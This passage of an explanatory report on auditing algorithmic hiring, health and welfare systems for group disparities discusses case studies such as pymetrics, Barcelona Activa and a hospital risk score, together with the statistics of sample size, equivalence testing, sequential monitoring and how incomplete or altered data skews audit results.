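Some people will be rejected everywhere they apply even if employers decide independently. As a rough guide, if each position independently rejected 42% of applicants, about 3% of people with four applications would be rejected every time (0.42⁴ ≈ 0.03). Bommasani and colleagues did this calculation with each position's actual rejection rate and found more people rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce, at every number of applications. One reason is that the company stores an applicant's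 games and reuses them for up to 330 days, so models that give similar weight to the same traits tend to reject the same people. In 42 cases, different employers used the same model.

For comparison, they reanalysed an experiment in which economists had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The number of candidates whom every company ignored was close to the number expected if the companies had decided independently. The comparison is biased towards their conclusion because the economists had designed the CVs to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ and some may be poor candidates for every job they try.

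To find out whether rejected applicants had chosen the wrong jobs, the researchers combined their records with a form of query access. They picked 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to run their stored games through 495 of its models. The company produced results for 939. Each got a recommendation from at least 52 models, so none was rejected by all of them. But nobody applies for every job, and in a simulation where people applied more widely, to positions that shared applicants with those they had chosen, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough.

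The researchers do not know whom the employers hired or whether recommended applicants would do the job well, so they could not calculate error rates or calibration. They also cannot rule out that some of the people whom every model rejected were weak candidates. The finding of adverse impact does not depend on this information, because a gap in selection rates is enough to open an investigation in the US. Race is also missing for about 60% of applicants, partly because employers decide whether pymetrics may ask, and the researchers did not try to guess it. They expect that more positions are affected than they found, because many had too few applicants of known race to test.

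### Where in the process a gap opens

A hiring process can produce a balanced final result even if it treats groups unequally at earlier stages. At Barcelona Activa, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, an impact ratio of about 0.93. The difference is not statistically significant. Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit limited to this total would have passed the system. The total is also one of the less reliable figures in the data, because the agency records little after the shortlist.

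The agency's records cover five years and show the stage each candidate reached, along with the salary band, sector and contract type of the vacancy. They reveal large differences in how often the agency shortlisted women and men:

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
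| Salary above €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |

This table includes two of the five disparities the audit lists, the gaps for mid-salary and full-time jobs. A third involves age and sex together. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, the agency shortlisted 13.3% of men and 10.4% of women.

Another disparity arises before shortlisting, when analysts match candidates to vacancies. The average minimum salary was €16,492 for vacancies matched to women and €17,639 for those matched to men. The gap persists within 15 of the 20 sectors and is statistically significant in 12 of them, so differences between sectors do not fully explain it.

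The last of the five is that no one in the data is aged 55 or over, although this age group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Older people may not be registering, searches may be excluding them, or someone may have removed them from the dataset before the audit.

Because the records are dated, the audit could also track the shortlisting gap between men and women over time. The gap shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. Overall shortlisting rates fell from about 18% to 9% in the same period, which alone would narrow the gap in percentage points. But the gap also shrank relative to the overall rate, from more than a third of it to about a seventh.

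The records show quite precisely where some gaps arise. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted, so their share fell between these two stages. The records do not show why. The agency does not record which search terms its analysts use or which candidates the platform leaves out of the results, and the dataset contains no information on skills or experience. Galdón-Clavell argues that women's preferences cannot explain the gap in full-time jobs, because analysts, not candidates, choose the matches. Differences in experience, the platform's ranking or the analysts' judgement could still explain it, and the audit does not claim to separate these causes.

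### Checking a score against another outcome

The best-known audit to trace a gap to its source used health records as well as scores. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that American hospitals use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores above the 97th percentile for extra care and asked doctors to consider everyone above the 55th.

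Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so the algorithm selected them about 1.6 times as often as White patients. Because selected patients received help, an auditor who had only these selection rates might have concluded that the algorithm favoured Black patients.

The researchers instead tested calibration by comparing outcomes for Black and White patients with the same score, and the result depended on the outcome they chose. The algorithm's developers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, and it was well calibrated for costs. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995.

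The score failed the test when the researchers used health as the outcome. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score, among other signs of poorer health.

The records also contained the explanation, which was that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that this gap reflects barriers to care, such as transport and work commitments, and poorer relations between Black patients and their doctors. An algorithm that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are, even if, like this one, it does not use race as an input.

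To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated a programme without the disparity. They replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The share of Black patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This widely quoted figure assumes that the hospital knows everyone's actual state of health, which no algorithm can predict perfectly. A more realistic estimate comes from three new models that the researchers trained on the same records, each to predict a different outcome:

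| Outcome the model predicts | Black patients in the top 3% of scores | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The choice of outcome nearly doubled the share of Black patients but had a smaller effect on how well the models found expensive or ill patients.

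Enrolment records showed that doctors' judgement did little to correct the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had enrolled patients at random among those with similar scores.

The researchers got their data from a hospital that used the algorithm, not from the company that made it, so they were able to finish their work before contacting the manufacturer and publish without being restricted by a confidentiality agreement. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. When the algorithm predicted a mixture of health and cost instead, the excess fell to 7,758.

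To trace the gap to the choice of outcome, the researchers needed to know what the algorithm predicted, but they did not need to inspect its internal calculations. An auditor who accepted the developer's outcome would have cleared the algorithm. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) write in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that the model was "competently predicting the wrong thing". They want audits to state who chose a system's objective and why the measure it uses represents the underlying goal.

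A faulty input can also cause a gap. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024) describes a risk score that relies on patients' family history, which is under-reported to different degrees in different racial groups. Without race as an input, the score underestimated the risk of Black participants. Adding race raised their share of the top half of scores from 66.1% to 74.4%. Auditors can find this kind of fault by comparing predicted with actual risk by race, but not by checking that the model ignores race.

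### Would finer totals have been enough?

An auditee might reply that many of these findings require only more detailed tables, not individual records, and for the pymetrics positions this is largely true. If the company published the number of applicants and recommendations by race for each position, anyone could calculate the impact ratios, the z values and the share of applications affected. The breakdown for Black women would require counts for each combination of race and sex.

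Applicant identifiers allowed Bommasani and colleagues to establish that 30.7% of Black applicants had applied for at least one position with adverse impact against them. Counts per position would not show how many people are affected, because someone who applies for two positions appears twice. They also would not show how many people the models reject everywhere. The workforce statistics that large American employers file with the government each year have the same problem, because they contain only totals and cannot be used to link one person's results at different companies. To rerun applicants through other models, the company also needs each person's stored games.

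Tables could have shown all five disparities in Barcelona. A count by age, compared with official labour statistics, would show that older candidates were missing. Showing the other four would have required the agency to publish the right breakdowns, and nobody knew in advance which ones would matter. Twenty sectors, three salary bands, two contract types, four age groups and two sexes make 960 combinations, before counting years or stages of the process. Many of these would contain so few people that publishing them could identify individuals.

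In the hospital case, a table of the average number of chronic conditions by race at each score would have exposed the problem. But someone would first have had to link the scores to health records, and a developer that set out to predict costs would more likely have published a table of costs, which would have shown almost no disparity. The researchers also needed individual records to train new models for their experiments with other outcomes.

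Auditors who cannot link outcomes to individuals can sometimes use totals instead. *Assessing racial bias in type 2 diabetes risk prediction algorithms* (Cronjé, Katsiferis and colleagues, 2023) compared the average risk that three diabetes models predicted for Black and White participants in a national health survey with the rates in official disease statistics, without following anyone to see who developed diabetes. This comparison can show that a model underestimates the risk of a whole group, but not whether the model is right at each score, because predictions that are too high for some people and too low for others can still give the correct average.

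Auditees can also object that an auditor with individual records can keep dividing the data until some group shows a gap. An auditor can guard against this by choosing the comparisons in advance or, as Bommasani and colleagues did, by correcting for the number of comparisons. But the correction also makes real disparities harder to detect. In their audit, it reduced the number of positions flagged for adverse impact against Hispanic applicants from 46 to six, and the auditors cannot tell from the data how many of the other 40 were false alarms.

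## How many cases does an audit need, and what may it then conclude?

Even a system that treats two groups identically will rarely select exactly the same share of each, so an auditor who finds a gap has to work out how large a gap chance alone could produce. That depends mainly on how many people are in each group.

### The margin of error

Suppose a system selects each member of a group with probability p, and the auditor records a 1 for everyone it selects and a 0 for everyone else. The uncertainty in the gap between two groups follows in four steps:

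1. One person's score has a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of p(1 − p).
2. The share selected in a group of n people is the average of n scores. If the scores are independent, averaging divides the variance by n, which gives p(1 − p)/n.
3. The variance of the difference between two independent groups is the sum of their variances.
4. The standard error (SE), the typical size of the chance error in the gap, is the square root of that sum.

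SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

In about 95% of samples, the estimated gap lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true gap. This distance is the 95% margin, and the estimate plus or minus the margin is the 95% confidence interval. Bommasani and colleagues calculated a z value for each job by dividing the estimated gap by a version of this standard error that assumes equal rates.

With rates near 50% and 500 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500), or 3.2 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error is 6.2 points. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the group size, so halving it requires four times as many people.

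| People in group A | People in group B | 95% margin at rates near 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 6.2 points |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 2.0 points |
| 500 | 50 | 14.5 points |
| 5,000 | 50 | 13.9 points |

An auditor who has every record from a given year knows that year's gap exactly. The margin of error still matters for conclusions about the system in general, including how it will treat next year's applicants.

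### Small groups

When group B has only 50 people, adding people to group A barely reduces the margin of error. With a million people in A, it would still be 13.9 points.

A file that looks large can contain very small groups. *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* describes a clinical dataset of 20,413 people, of whom 508 were Asian. A random sample of 511 people from it would include about 13 Asian patients.

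Fixed thresholds do not adjust for group size. If a system selects half of each group and each group has 50 people, chance alone will push the impact ratio below 0.8 in about a quarter of audits. With 500 people in each group, this almost never happens.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the threshold with a test that adapts to the size of the group. The test compares a group with everyone outside it, using the number of people selected and the number refused on each side. If all four counts are at least 30, the auditor uses a confidence interval like the one above. Otherwise, the auditor uses a Bayesian method, which starts by treating all combinations of the four corresponding proportions as equally plausible and then updates their plausibility with the counts. The auditor draws many plausible gaps from the updated distribution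 and reports a disparity if the middle 95% of them excludes zero.

Ferrara and colleagues also calculate the smallest group for which an audit could show that the system disadvantages it. If a system refuses 90% of people overall, the group needs at least 35 members, and the system must have refused all of them. If 35 people faced the same 90% risk as everyone else, all of them would be refused about 2.5% of the time (0.9³⁵), so refusal of everyone in a smaller group is too likely to be chance. A smaller group can be enough when refusals are rarer. With 30% refused overall, six refusals in a group of ten are enough.

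The test checks only whether the gap differs from zero, so in very large groups it can report a disparity too small to matter. With a million people in each group, the margin of error is 0.14 percentage points. An auditor of a large system still has to decide what size of gap is acceptable.

### Why error rates need more people

A selection rate uses everyone in the group, but a true positive rate uses only the true cases. Take the earlier fraud detector, in the version that treated honest people in A worse. The three gaps in this table were all exactly 10 points, but the auditor can estimate some of them much more precisely than others:

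| Measure | People per group it uses | Rate in A | Rate in B | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 1,000 | 30% | 20% | 6.2 to 13.8 points |
| False positive rate | 800 | 20% | 10% | 6.5 to 13.5 points |
| True positive rate | 200 | 70% | 60% | 0.7 to 19.3 points |

Before collecting data, an auditor can calculate the smallest gap that a test would find 80% of the time. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, use this formula for the minimum detectable effect (MDE) in true positive rates:

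MDE = (1.96 + 0.84) × √[2p(1 − p)/n]

Here n is the number of true cases in the smallest group, 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80%. With rates near 50%, finding a 5-point gap takes about 1,570 true cases in each group. The auditor therefore needs about 7,850 people per group if one person in five is a true case, and about 78,500 if one in 50 is.

Roy and colleagues tried their audit on artificial patient records for 16 diseases. The largest gap in error rates between age groups averaged 11 points, and it was not statistically significant for any disease. But the smallest age group had only about 30 true cases, so the test could reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more. Reporting "no significant disparity by age" without that 33-point limit would mislead a reader, because the audit could not reliably detect a gap as small as the one it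 measured.

### Who has to prove what

Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that stands unless the evidence against it is strong enough. They compare it to a legal presumption, which places the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. If the law tolerates a gap of up to 5 points, there are two possible presumptions:

- **Compliance:** the gap is at most 5 points, and the auditor has to prove that it is larger.
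- **Non-compliance:** the gap is more than 5 points, and the company has to prove that it is not.

An audit that presumes compliance can raise a false alarm about a compliant system or miss a real violation. (Statisticians call these errors false positives and false negatives, the same terms used for the errors of the system under audit.) The usual approach is to cap the false alarm rate, often at 5%, and then look for the test that misses the fewest violations. That test can still miss many. With 500 people per group and rates near 50%, a test for any gap at all misses a true gap of 5 points about 65% of the time.

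Suppose an auditor estimates a gap of 3 points. The table shows which presumptions survive, using the usual 5% false alarm rate:

| | 500 people per group | 5,000 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval | −3.2 to 9.2 points | 1.0 to 5.0 points |
| "There is no gap" | Stands | Rejected |
| "The gap is at most 5 points" | Stands | Stands |
| "The gap is more than 5 points" | Stands | Rejected |

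With 500 people per group, the auditor can neither show a disparity nor rule out one of 5 points, so the system passes only if the law presumes compliance. With 5,000 per group, the presumption no longer matters, because the auditor can show that a gap exists and is within the tolerance.

The presumption also affects how much data a company will share. Cen and Alur point out that a company that passes by default has little reason to give an auditor evidence. New York City's law on hiring tools does not say which period the data must cover, so under a presumption of compliance an employer gains by releasing as little as possible. Under a presumption of noncompliance, the employer fails unless it provides enough data.

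The city's rules also do not specify the null hypothesis for the "statistically significant" result they require. Cen and Alur observe that a significant result can be evidence against a null hypothesis but cannot confirm it. If the null hypothesis is that the hiring tool complies, and the tool does comply, no amount of data will reliably produce a significant result.

### Showing that a gap is small

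An auditor who wants to show that a gap is small needs an equivalence test. With a tolerance of 5 points, the auditor tests two claims, that the gap is +5 or more and that it is −5 or less. The system passes only if the auditor can reject both at the 5% level. Zhang and Chu (2026) use this procedure in *Same Model, Different People* and note that it amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5.

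With 500 people per group, the 90% interval for the 3-point estimate runs from −2.2 to 8.2 points, so the system fails the equivalence test. With 5,000 per group, the interval runs from 1.4 to 4.6 points, and the system passes.

Equivalence tests need a lot of data when the true gap is close to the tolerance. To have an 80% chance of passing, a system with no gap needs about 1,700 people per group, and a system with a true gap of 3 points needs about 7,700. With fewer than about 540 people per group, a system whose selection rates are near 50% cannot pass even if the rates are identical. A small employer might therefore never be able to prove that its hiring tool complies, which is a serious objection to presuming non-compliance everywhere. Cen and Alur leave the choice open and say it may depend on context.

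### Testing many groups at once

If a system treats 20 independent groups equally, an auditor who tests each group at the 5% level still has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) offers different protection depending on whether the auditor wants to certify groups as fairly treated or flag groups as badly treated.

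A false certificate can leave people unprotected, so for certification they calculate bounds that are valid for all the groups at once. Their method is a form of bootstrap, which estimates chance error by resampling the auditor's own records:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the records, with replacement, so that some people appear twice and others not at all.
2. For every group, calculate how far its disparity in the new sample is from its disparity in the original records.
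3. Adjust these deviations for group size and keep the largest.
4. Repeat this several hundred times and find the value that the largest deviation stays below in 95% of the repetitions. This value sets the margin for every group.

Because the margin covers the worst deviation in any group, the auditor can look at the results before choosing which groups to report. The method also accounts for overlap between groups, such as women and women under 25, which simpler corrections ignore. The guarantee holds only for large samples. With 100 or 200 records, bounds that should have held in 90% of simulated trials held in 81% to 87%.

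Cherian and Candès accept more false alarms when flagging because they consider a false flag less harmful than a false certificate. They limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong, with the same correction that Bommasani and colleagues used for jobs.

They applied both methods to the COMPAS data ProPublica had obtained. With the false discovery rate set at 10%, they looked for combinations of race, sex and age whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above the average for all 6,781 defendants. The method flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, so the disparity ProPublica reported for black defendants is also related to age.

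The certification method supported the developer's reply. It showed with 90% confidence that, among defendants whom COMPAS rated high risk, black defendants were at least 1.87 percentage points more likely to reoffend than white defendants, so a high-risk rating was no less accurate for black defendants.

### Monitoring that can stop at any time

Systems change after an audit, so a regulator may want to keep checking. If it tests a fair system on each new month's data at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm passes 50% after 14 months. Retesting the accumulated data until a result is significant also raises the false alarm rate.

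Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, give auditors a test that stays valid however often they look at the results. The auditor starts with an imaginary £1 and bets on each new pair of decisions, one from each group, before seeing them. Each bet multiplies the money by

1 + λ × (A's decision − B's decision)

where a decision is 1 if the system flags the person and 0 if it does not, and λ is the share of the money at stake. If λ is 0.2, the money grows by 20% when the system flags only the person from A and shrinks by 20% when it flags only the person from B. It stays the same when the two decisions match.

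If the system flags both groups at the same rate, gains and losses are equally likely, and the expected value of the money stays at £1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches £20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the betting lasts. The auditor can stop and report a disparity as soon as the money reaches £20, with a false alarm rate of at most 5%.

Suppose the system flags 30% of people in A and 20% in B. It will flag only the person from A in 24% of pairs and only the person from B in 14%, so with λ at 0.2 the money typically reaches £20 after about 240 pairs. A real auditor does not know the gap or its direction in advance, so Chugg and colleagues adjust λ after every pair based on the results so far, making it negative to bet on group B.

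The expected waiting time is roughly proportional to 1/gap², so a gap half as large takes about four times as long to detect. If the law allows some gap, the waiting time depends only on the excess, so a 7-point gap with a 5-point tolerance takes about as long to detect as a 2-point gap with no tolerance.

In experiments on credit and census data, repeating an ordinary test without correction produced far too many false alarms. Correcting for repeated testing reduced them, but the corrected test usually took longer than the betting method to detect unfair models. The betting method also detected unfairness in a model that the researchers switched from fair to unfair after 400 steps.

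This test can show that a system is unfair but never that it is fair. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* adds a verdict of compliance, and the audit is inconclusive if the data run out before there is enough evidence for either verdict. The table shows 20 runs of each audit on models that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. The auditor saw only decisions, compared men with women, and allowed a gap of 5 points.

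| Measure and dataset | True gap | Average queries | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, Adult | 17.2 points | 191 | 20 violation |
| Selection rate, American Community Survey | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 15 violation, 5 inconclusive |
| True positive rate, Adult | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 4 violation, 16 inconclusive |
| True positive rate, American Community Survey | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 14 compliance, 6 inconclusive |

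The audit ended without a verdict more often when the true gap was closer to the tolerance. Seeing scores or logits instead of decisions did not help for the 7.5-point gap. The method's false alarm rate is only approximate, whereas the betting method guarantees an upper limit on its rate.

### Errors that more cases do not reduce

All these methods deal with sampling error, the chance difference between the people in the data and the people the system affects. Missing information can also bias the estimate in one direction, and collecting more data of the same kind does not correct this.

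Suppose a benefits agency flags 530 of 1,000 claimants in group A and 500 of 1,000 in group B, a gap of 3 percentage points. Sixty of the flagged claimants in A then withdraw their claims, and the agency deletes their records before the audit. The auditor sees 470 flags among 940 people in A, or 50%, and finds no gap. With a sample of 500 per group, the interval would be about −6 to +6 points, which includes the true gap. With 50,000 per group, it would be about −0.6 to +0.6, and the auditor would wrongly rule out a 3-point gap.

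An auditor can sometimes correct for an unrepresentative sample. Chugg and colleagues give more weight to people who were less likely to be included in the data. This requires knowing those probabilities at least approximately, and everyone must have had some chance of inclusion, so the method cannot correct for the deleted claimants, who had none. Researchers can measure such biases in simulated audits, where they know the true gap, but an auditor who sees only the agency's file cannot.

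An auditor might also test a version of the system that differs from the one in use. Zhang and Chu had a language model with 24 billion parameters classify 20,000 people in US survey data as employed or not. With full-precision arithmetic, the share classified as employed differed between men and women by 5.7 percentage points, so the model failed at a tolerance of 5. When they ran the same model in a lower-precision format of a kind companies commonly use, the gap was 4.2 points and the model passed.

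The low-precision version is not necessarily fairer. It classified 54% of people as employed instead of 45%, and it also failed with that share held constant. The original verdict was also uncertain, because the 95% interval for the 5.7-point gap ran from 4.3 to 7.0, which included the threshold. In tests of other models, changing the format altered 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose interval included the threshold and none of the other 43.

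### Levels of assurance

A confidence interval describes only sampling error, so readers also need to know how much the auditor had to trust the auditee. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels to describe this. The scale applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models and covers safety and security, not disparities between groups.

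The January 2026 proposal recommends the first level, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a baseline for all such developers. At the second, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the organisation as a whole. The proposal recommends this level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the fourth and highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The proposal describes the third and fourth levels as not yet feasible.

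For decision systems, a similar scale could record who calculated the figures and from what data. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes direct assessment, in which the auditor tests the system, from indirect verification, in which the auditee runs the tests and the auditor checks its evidence and procedures against published criteria.

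Lam and colleagues, most of whom work for the audit firm BABL AI, designed their criteria for New York's hiring audits around indirect verification. They argue that this approach is more efficient and that auditors judge tests more impartially when someone else ran them. They concede that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping. An auditor who checks only procedures would also struggle to notice the deleted claims in the benefits example, unless the procedures covered how the agency assembled its file.

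Assurance levels do not measure precision. Even an auditor with full access to a company's staff, code and records has a margin of error of 20 percentage points if there are only 50 people in each group and selection rates are near 50%. Seeing inside the model may answer other questions, but it does not add cases. An assurance scale for decision systems would therefore have to supplement the confidence interval.

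Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold, and to lapse when those conditions change. A disparity audit could name the model version, selection threshold and applicant mix. Zhang and Chu propose a similar rule for the hardware and software that run a model. A change to either reopens the audit and requires scoring the same records again to check the result.

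## How far does reliability fall when auditors get less or altered data?

Zaccour and colleagues simulated both sides of an audit to find out how much incomplete or altered data changes the result. They trained a model as an organisation would, measured the gap between groups using complete records, and then measured it again after shrinking or altering the data.

### How the simulation worked

They used two public American datasets:

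| | Recidivism | Health insurance |
|---|---|---|
| People | 25,835 released on parole in Georgia, 2013 to 2015 | 221,702 on low incomes in New York State, 2015 to 2018 |
| What the model predicts | Reoffending within three years | Cover by public health insurance |
| Groups compared | Black and White | Black or Native American, and White |
| Model's accuracy | 68% | 77% |
| Records in each audit | About 7,750 | About 66,500 |
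| Main measure | Statistical parity difference | Average odds difference |

Both models were of a type called XGBoost, which adds up the results of many small decision trees. Three other types, including logistic regression, gave similar results. Each simulated audit ran as follows:

1. Split the dataset at random, giving 70% to the organisation to train its model and 30% to the auditor.
2. Run the model on the auditor's complete records and calculate the gap between groups, resampling the records 500 times to capture chance error.
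3. Repeat this for 100 random splits and calculate a 95% interval from the results. This baseline interval stands in for the true gap.
4. Shrink or alter the auditor's data, calculate the gap again and compare it with the baseline.

The auditor has one of three kinds of access. In Scenario A, the auditor receives only a confusion matrix for each group. In Scenario B, the auditor has a record for each person that includes their group and outcome, and either receives the model's outputs or can run the records through the model. In Scenario C, the auditor has similar records but neither the outputs nor the model, so the auditor trains a copy of the model on 70% of the records and measures the gap on the other 30%.

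An auditor can raise a false alarm, miss a disparity, or name the wrong group as disadvantaged. For a finer measure, the researchers also calculated the share of new estimates that fell within the baseline interval.

Both models had fairly small racial gaps, so the researchers created large-gap versions by changing people's recorded race. They assigned 95% of those with a positive prediction to the disadvantaged group and the rest to the other group. This table shows the share of estimates within the baseline interval in Scenarios A and B:

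| What the auditor receives | Recidivism, small gap | Recidivism, large gap | Insurance, small gap | Insurance, large gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totals with a little noise (ε = 0.5) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Totals with more noise (ε = 0.05) | 94% | 63% | 99% | 73% |
| 30% of the records | 72% | 65% | 70% | 64% |
| Records without the weakest input | 93% | 12% | 61% | 51% |
| Records without the six weakest inputs | 92% | Under 1% | 5% | Under 1% |
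| Records with 5% of key values missing for one group | 73% | Under 1% | 50% | 5% |
| Synthetic records (CTGAN) | 3% | Under 1% | 6% | Under 1% |
| Synthetic records (PrivBayes) | 7% | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

An estimate can fall outside the interval and still show the gap in the right direction, so a low percentage does not always mean a wrong conclusion. With 66,500 records, the 95% margin for a gap in selection rates is less than one percentage point, so even a slight shift can move an estimate outside the interval.

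### Smaller samples

When the auditor kept 30% of the records, an average of 68% of estimates fell within the baseline interval, which is close to what sampling error predicts. Keeping a fraction f of the records multiplies the standard error by 1/√f, so the expected share is the chance that a normally distributed error falls within 1.96 × √f standard errors of zero.

| Share of records kept | Expected share within the interval | Average in the simulation |
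|---|---|---|
| 80% | 92% | 90% |
| 30% | 72% | 68% |
| 3% | 27% | 22% |

The 68% therefore reflects how much smaller the sample is than the original, not how large the error is. A 30% sample contains about 20,000 people from the insurance file and about 2,300 from the recidivism file, yet both samples produced similar percentages.

The absolute number of people sampled matters more for the auditor's conclusion. The recidivism model put Black defendants at a 7-percentage-point disadvantage, but Zaccour and colleagues report that more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people, and 25% of samples of 500, showed a disadvantage for White defendants instead.

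The standard error formula predicts far fewer reversals. A sample of 1,000 contains about 575 Black and 425 White people, and the model's accuracy figures imply that it flags about 70% of everyone. The standard error of the gap is then 2.9 points, so a 7-point gap is 2.4 standard errors from zero, and chance should reverse it in about 1% of samples.

Two features of the simulation could explain the difference. Resampling a small sample adds a second round of chance error to the first, which doubles the variance. In Scenario C, the auditor also uses only 30% of the sample to measure the gap. The table shows how often each would reverse a 7-point gap:

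| | Samples of 1,000 | Samples of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error alone | 1% | 5% |
| With resampling | 5% | 12% |
| Scenario C | 10% | 18% |
| Scenario C with resampling | 18% | 26% |
| Reported by the researchers | Over 10% | 25% |

The true gap may also vary between splits, because a new model is trained for each one. The paper does not say which of these applies. An auditor with one random sample of 1,000 real records and the model's real outputs should expect a risk closer to 1% than to 10% for a gap of this size, and about 25% for a 2-point gap.

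### Missing inputs and missing values

Auditees often delete fields before they share records, because data protection law requires them to share no more than necessary. Zaccour and colleagues deleted the inputs one at a time, starting with the one that influenced the model least.

How far reliability falls depends on when the auditee deletes inputs. If it runs the model on complete records and deletes inputs afterwards, the outputs and every comparison between groups stay the same. The simulation removes inputs first, and the auditor then runs the incomplete records through the model or trains a copy of the model on them.

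Across both datasets and three measures, an average of 60% of Scenario B estimates fell within the baseline interval when one of 18 inputs was missing, and 26% when six were missing. These figures do not support the researchers' statement, in their discussion, that removing most of the inputs does not affect the estimates. The researchers themselves describe the estimates as unreliable once five to seven weak inputs are missing from the recidivism data, or only two or three from the insurance data.

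The narrow baseline intervals explain part of the conflict, since some of these estimates would still have led to the right conclusion. But when the true gap was large, missing inputs pulled the estimate towards zero, and losing a strong input could hide the gap altogether. Without a list of the model's inputs, an auditor cannot tell that one is missing.

In another test, the researchers deleted some values of the five most important inputs, but only for the disadvantaged group. Real files often have this pattern because disadvantaged people tend to have less complete records. With 1% of the values missing, 72% of Scenario B estimates stayed within the baseline interval. That share fell to 37% with 5% missing and to 6% with 20% missing.

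Missing values made the auditor slightly underestimate large disparities, but overestimate the disparity where the model treated the groups about equally. In *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, a summary for general readers, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) advise taking a disparity seriously even if the data is imperfect, since incomplete data tends to hide disparities. This is reasonable when whole inputs are missing, but when one group's records have more blanks than the other's, the auditor first has to rule out that the blanks produced the disparity.

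The auditor also needs to know whether the organisation's own records had the same blanks. If they did, the system made its decisions from incomplete information about one group, and the resulting gap is real.

### Rebuilding the model

With complete records, auditing a copy of the model worked about as well as auditing the original, provided the auditor measured the gap on the same number of people. But the auditor needs many more records in total, because most of them are used to train the copy. For the recidivism model, Zaccour and colleagues estimate that the auditor would need roughly 20,000 records instead of 7,750 to keep 90% of estimates within the baseline interval.

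This result assumes that the auditor knows the type and all the settings of the organisation's model, and has records from the same population as its training data. A real auditor would rarely have both advantages. Cen and Alur's point that the same data can produce many different models also applies to the copy. The researchers accept that under worse conditions the method is highly likely to mislead. An auditor who finds a gap in a copy has evidence about what such a model would do, but still has to show that the organisation's model does the same.

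In the Scenario C results for large gaps, about 69% of estimates fell within the baseline interval when the records were complete. Deleting only the weakest input, or only 1% of the key values for one group, reduced that share to below 1%. This is puzzling because such small deletions should not have so large an effect.

A possible cause is the way the researchers created the large gaps. In reality, a gap usually arises because a group differs in income, address or other inputs, and a copy of the model can learn the same pattern from them. Here, the recorded race depends on the original model's prediction. Whenever the copy disagrees with the original, the gap shrinks. If the copy reverses 10% of the positive predictions and 10% of the negative ones, a 50-point gap becomes

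50 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.1) = 40 points.

The same effect would exaggerate the harm from missing inputs in Scenario B, because incomplete records also change some of the model's predictions. The effect does not explain why the copies trained on complete records did so well, unless the researchers assigned race differently in that test. Until someone repeats the simulation with large gaps that arise naturally, it is safer to rely on the small-gap results.

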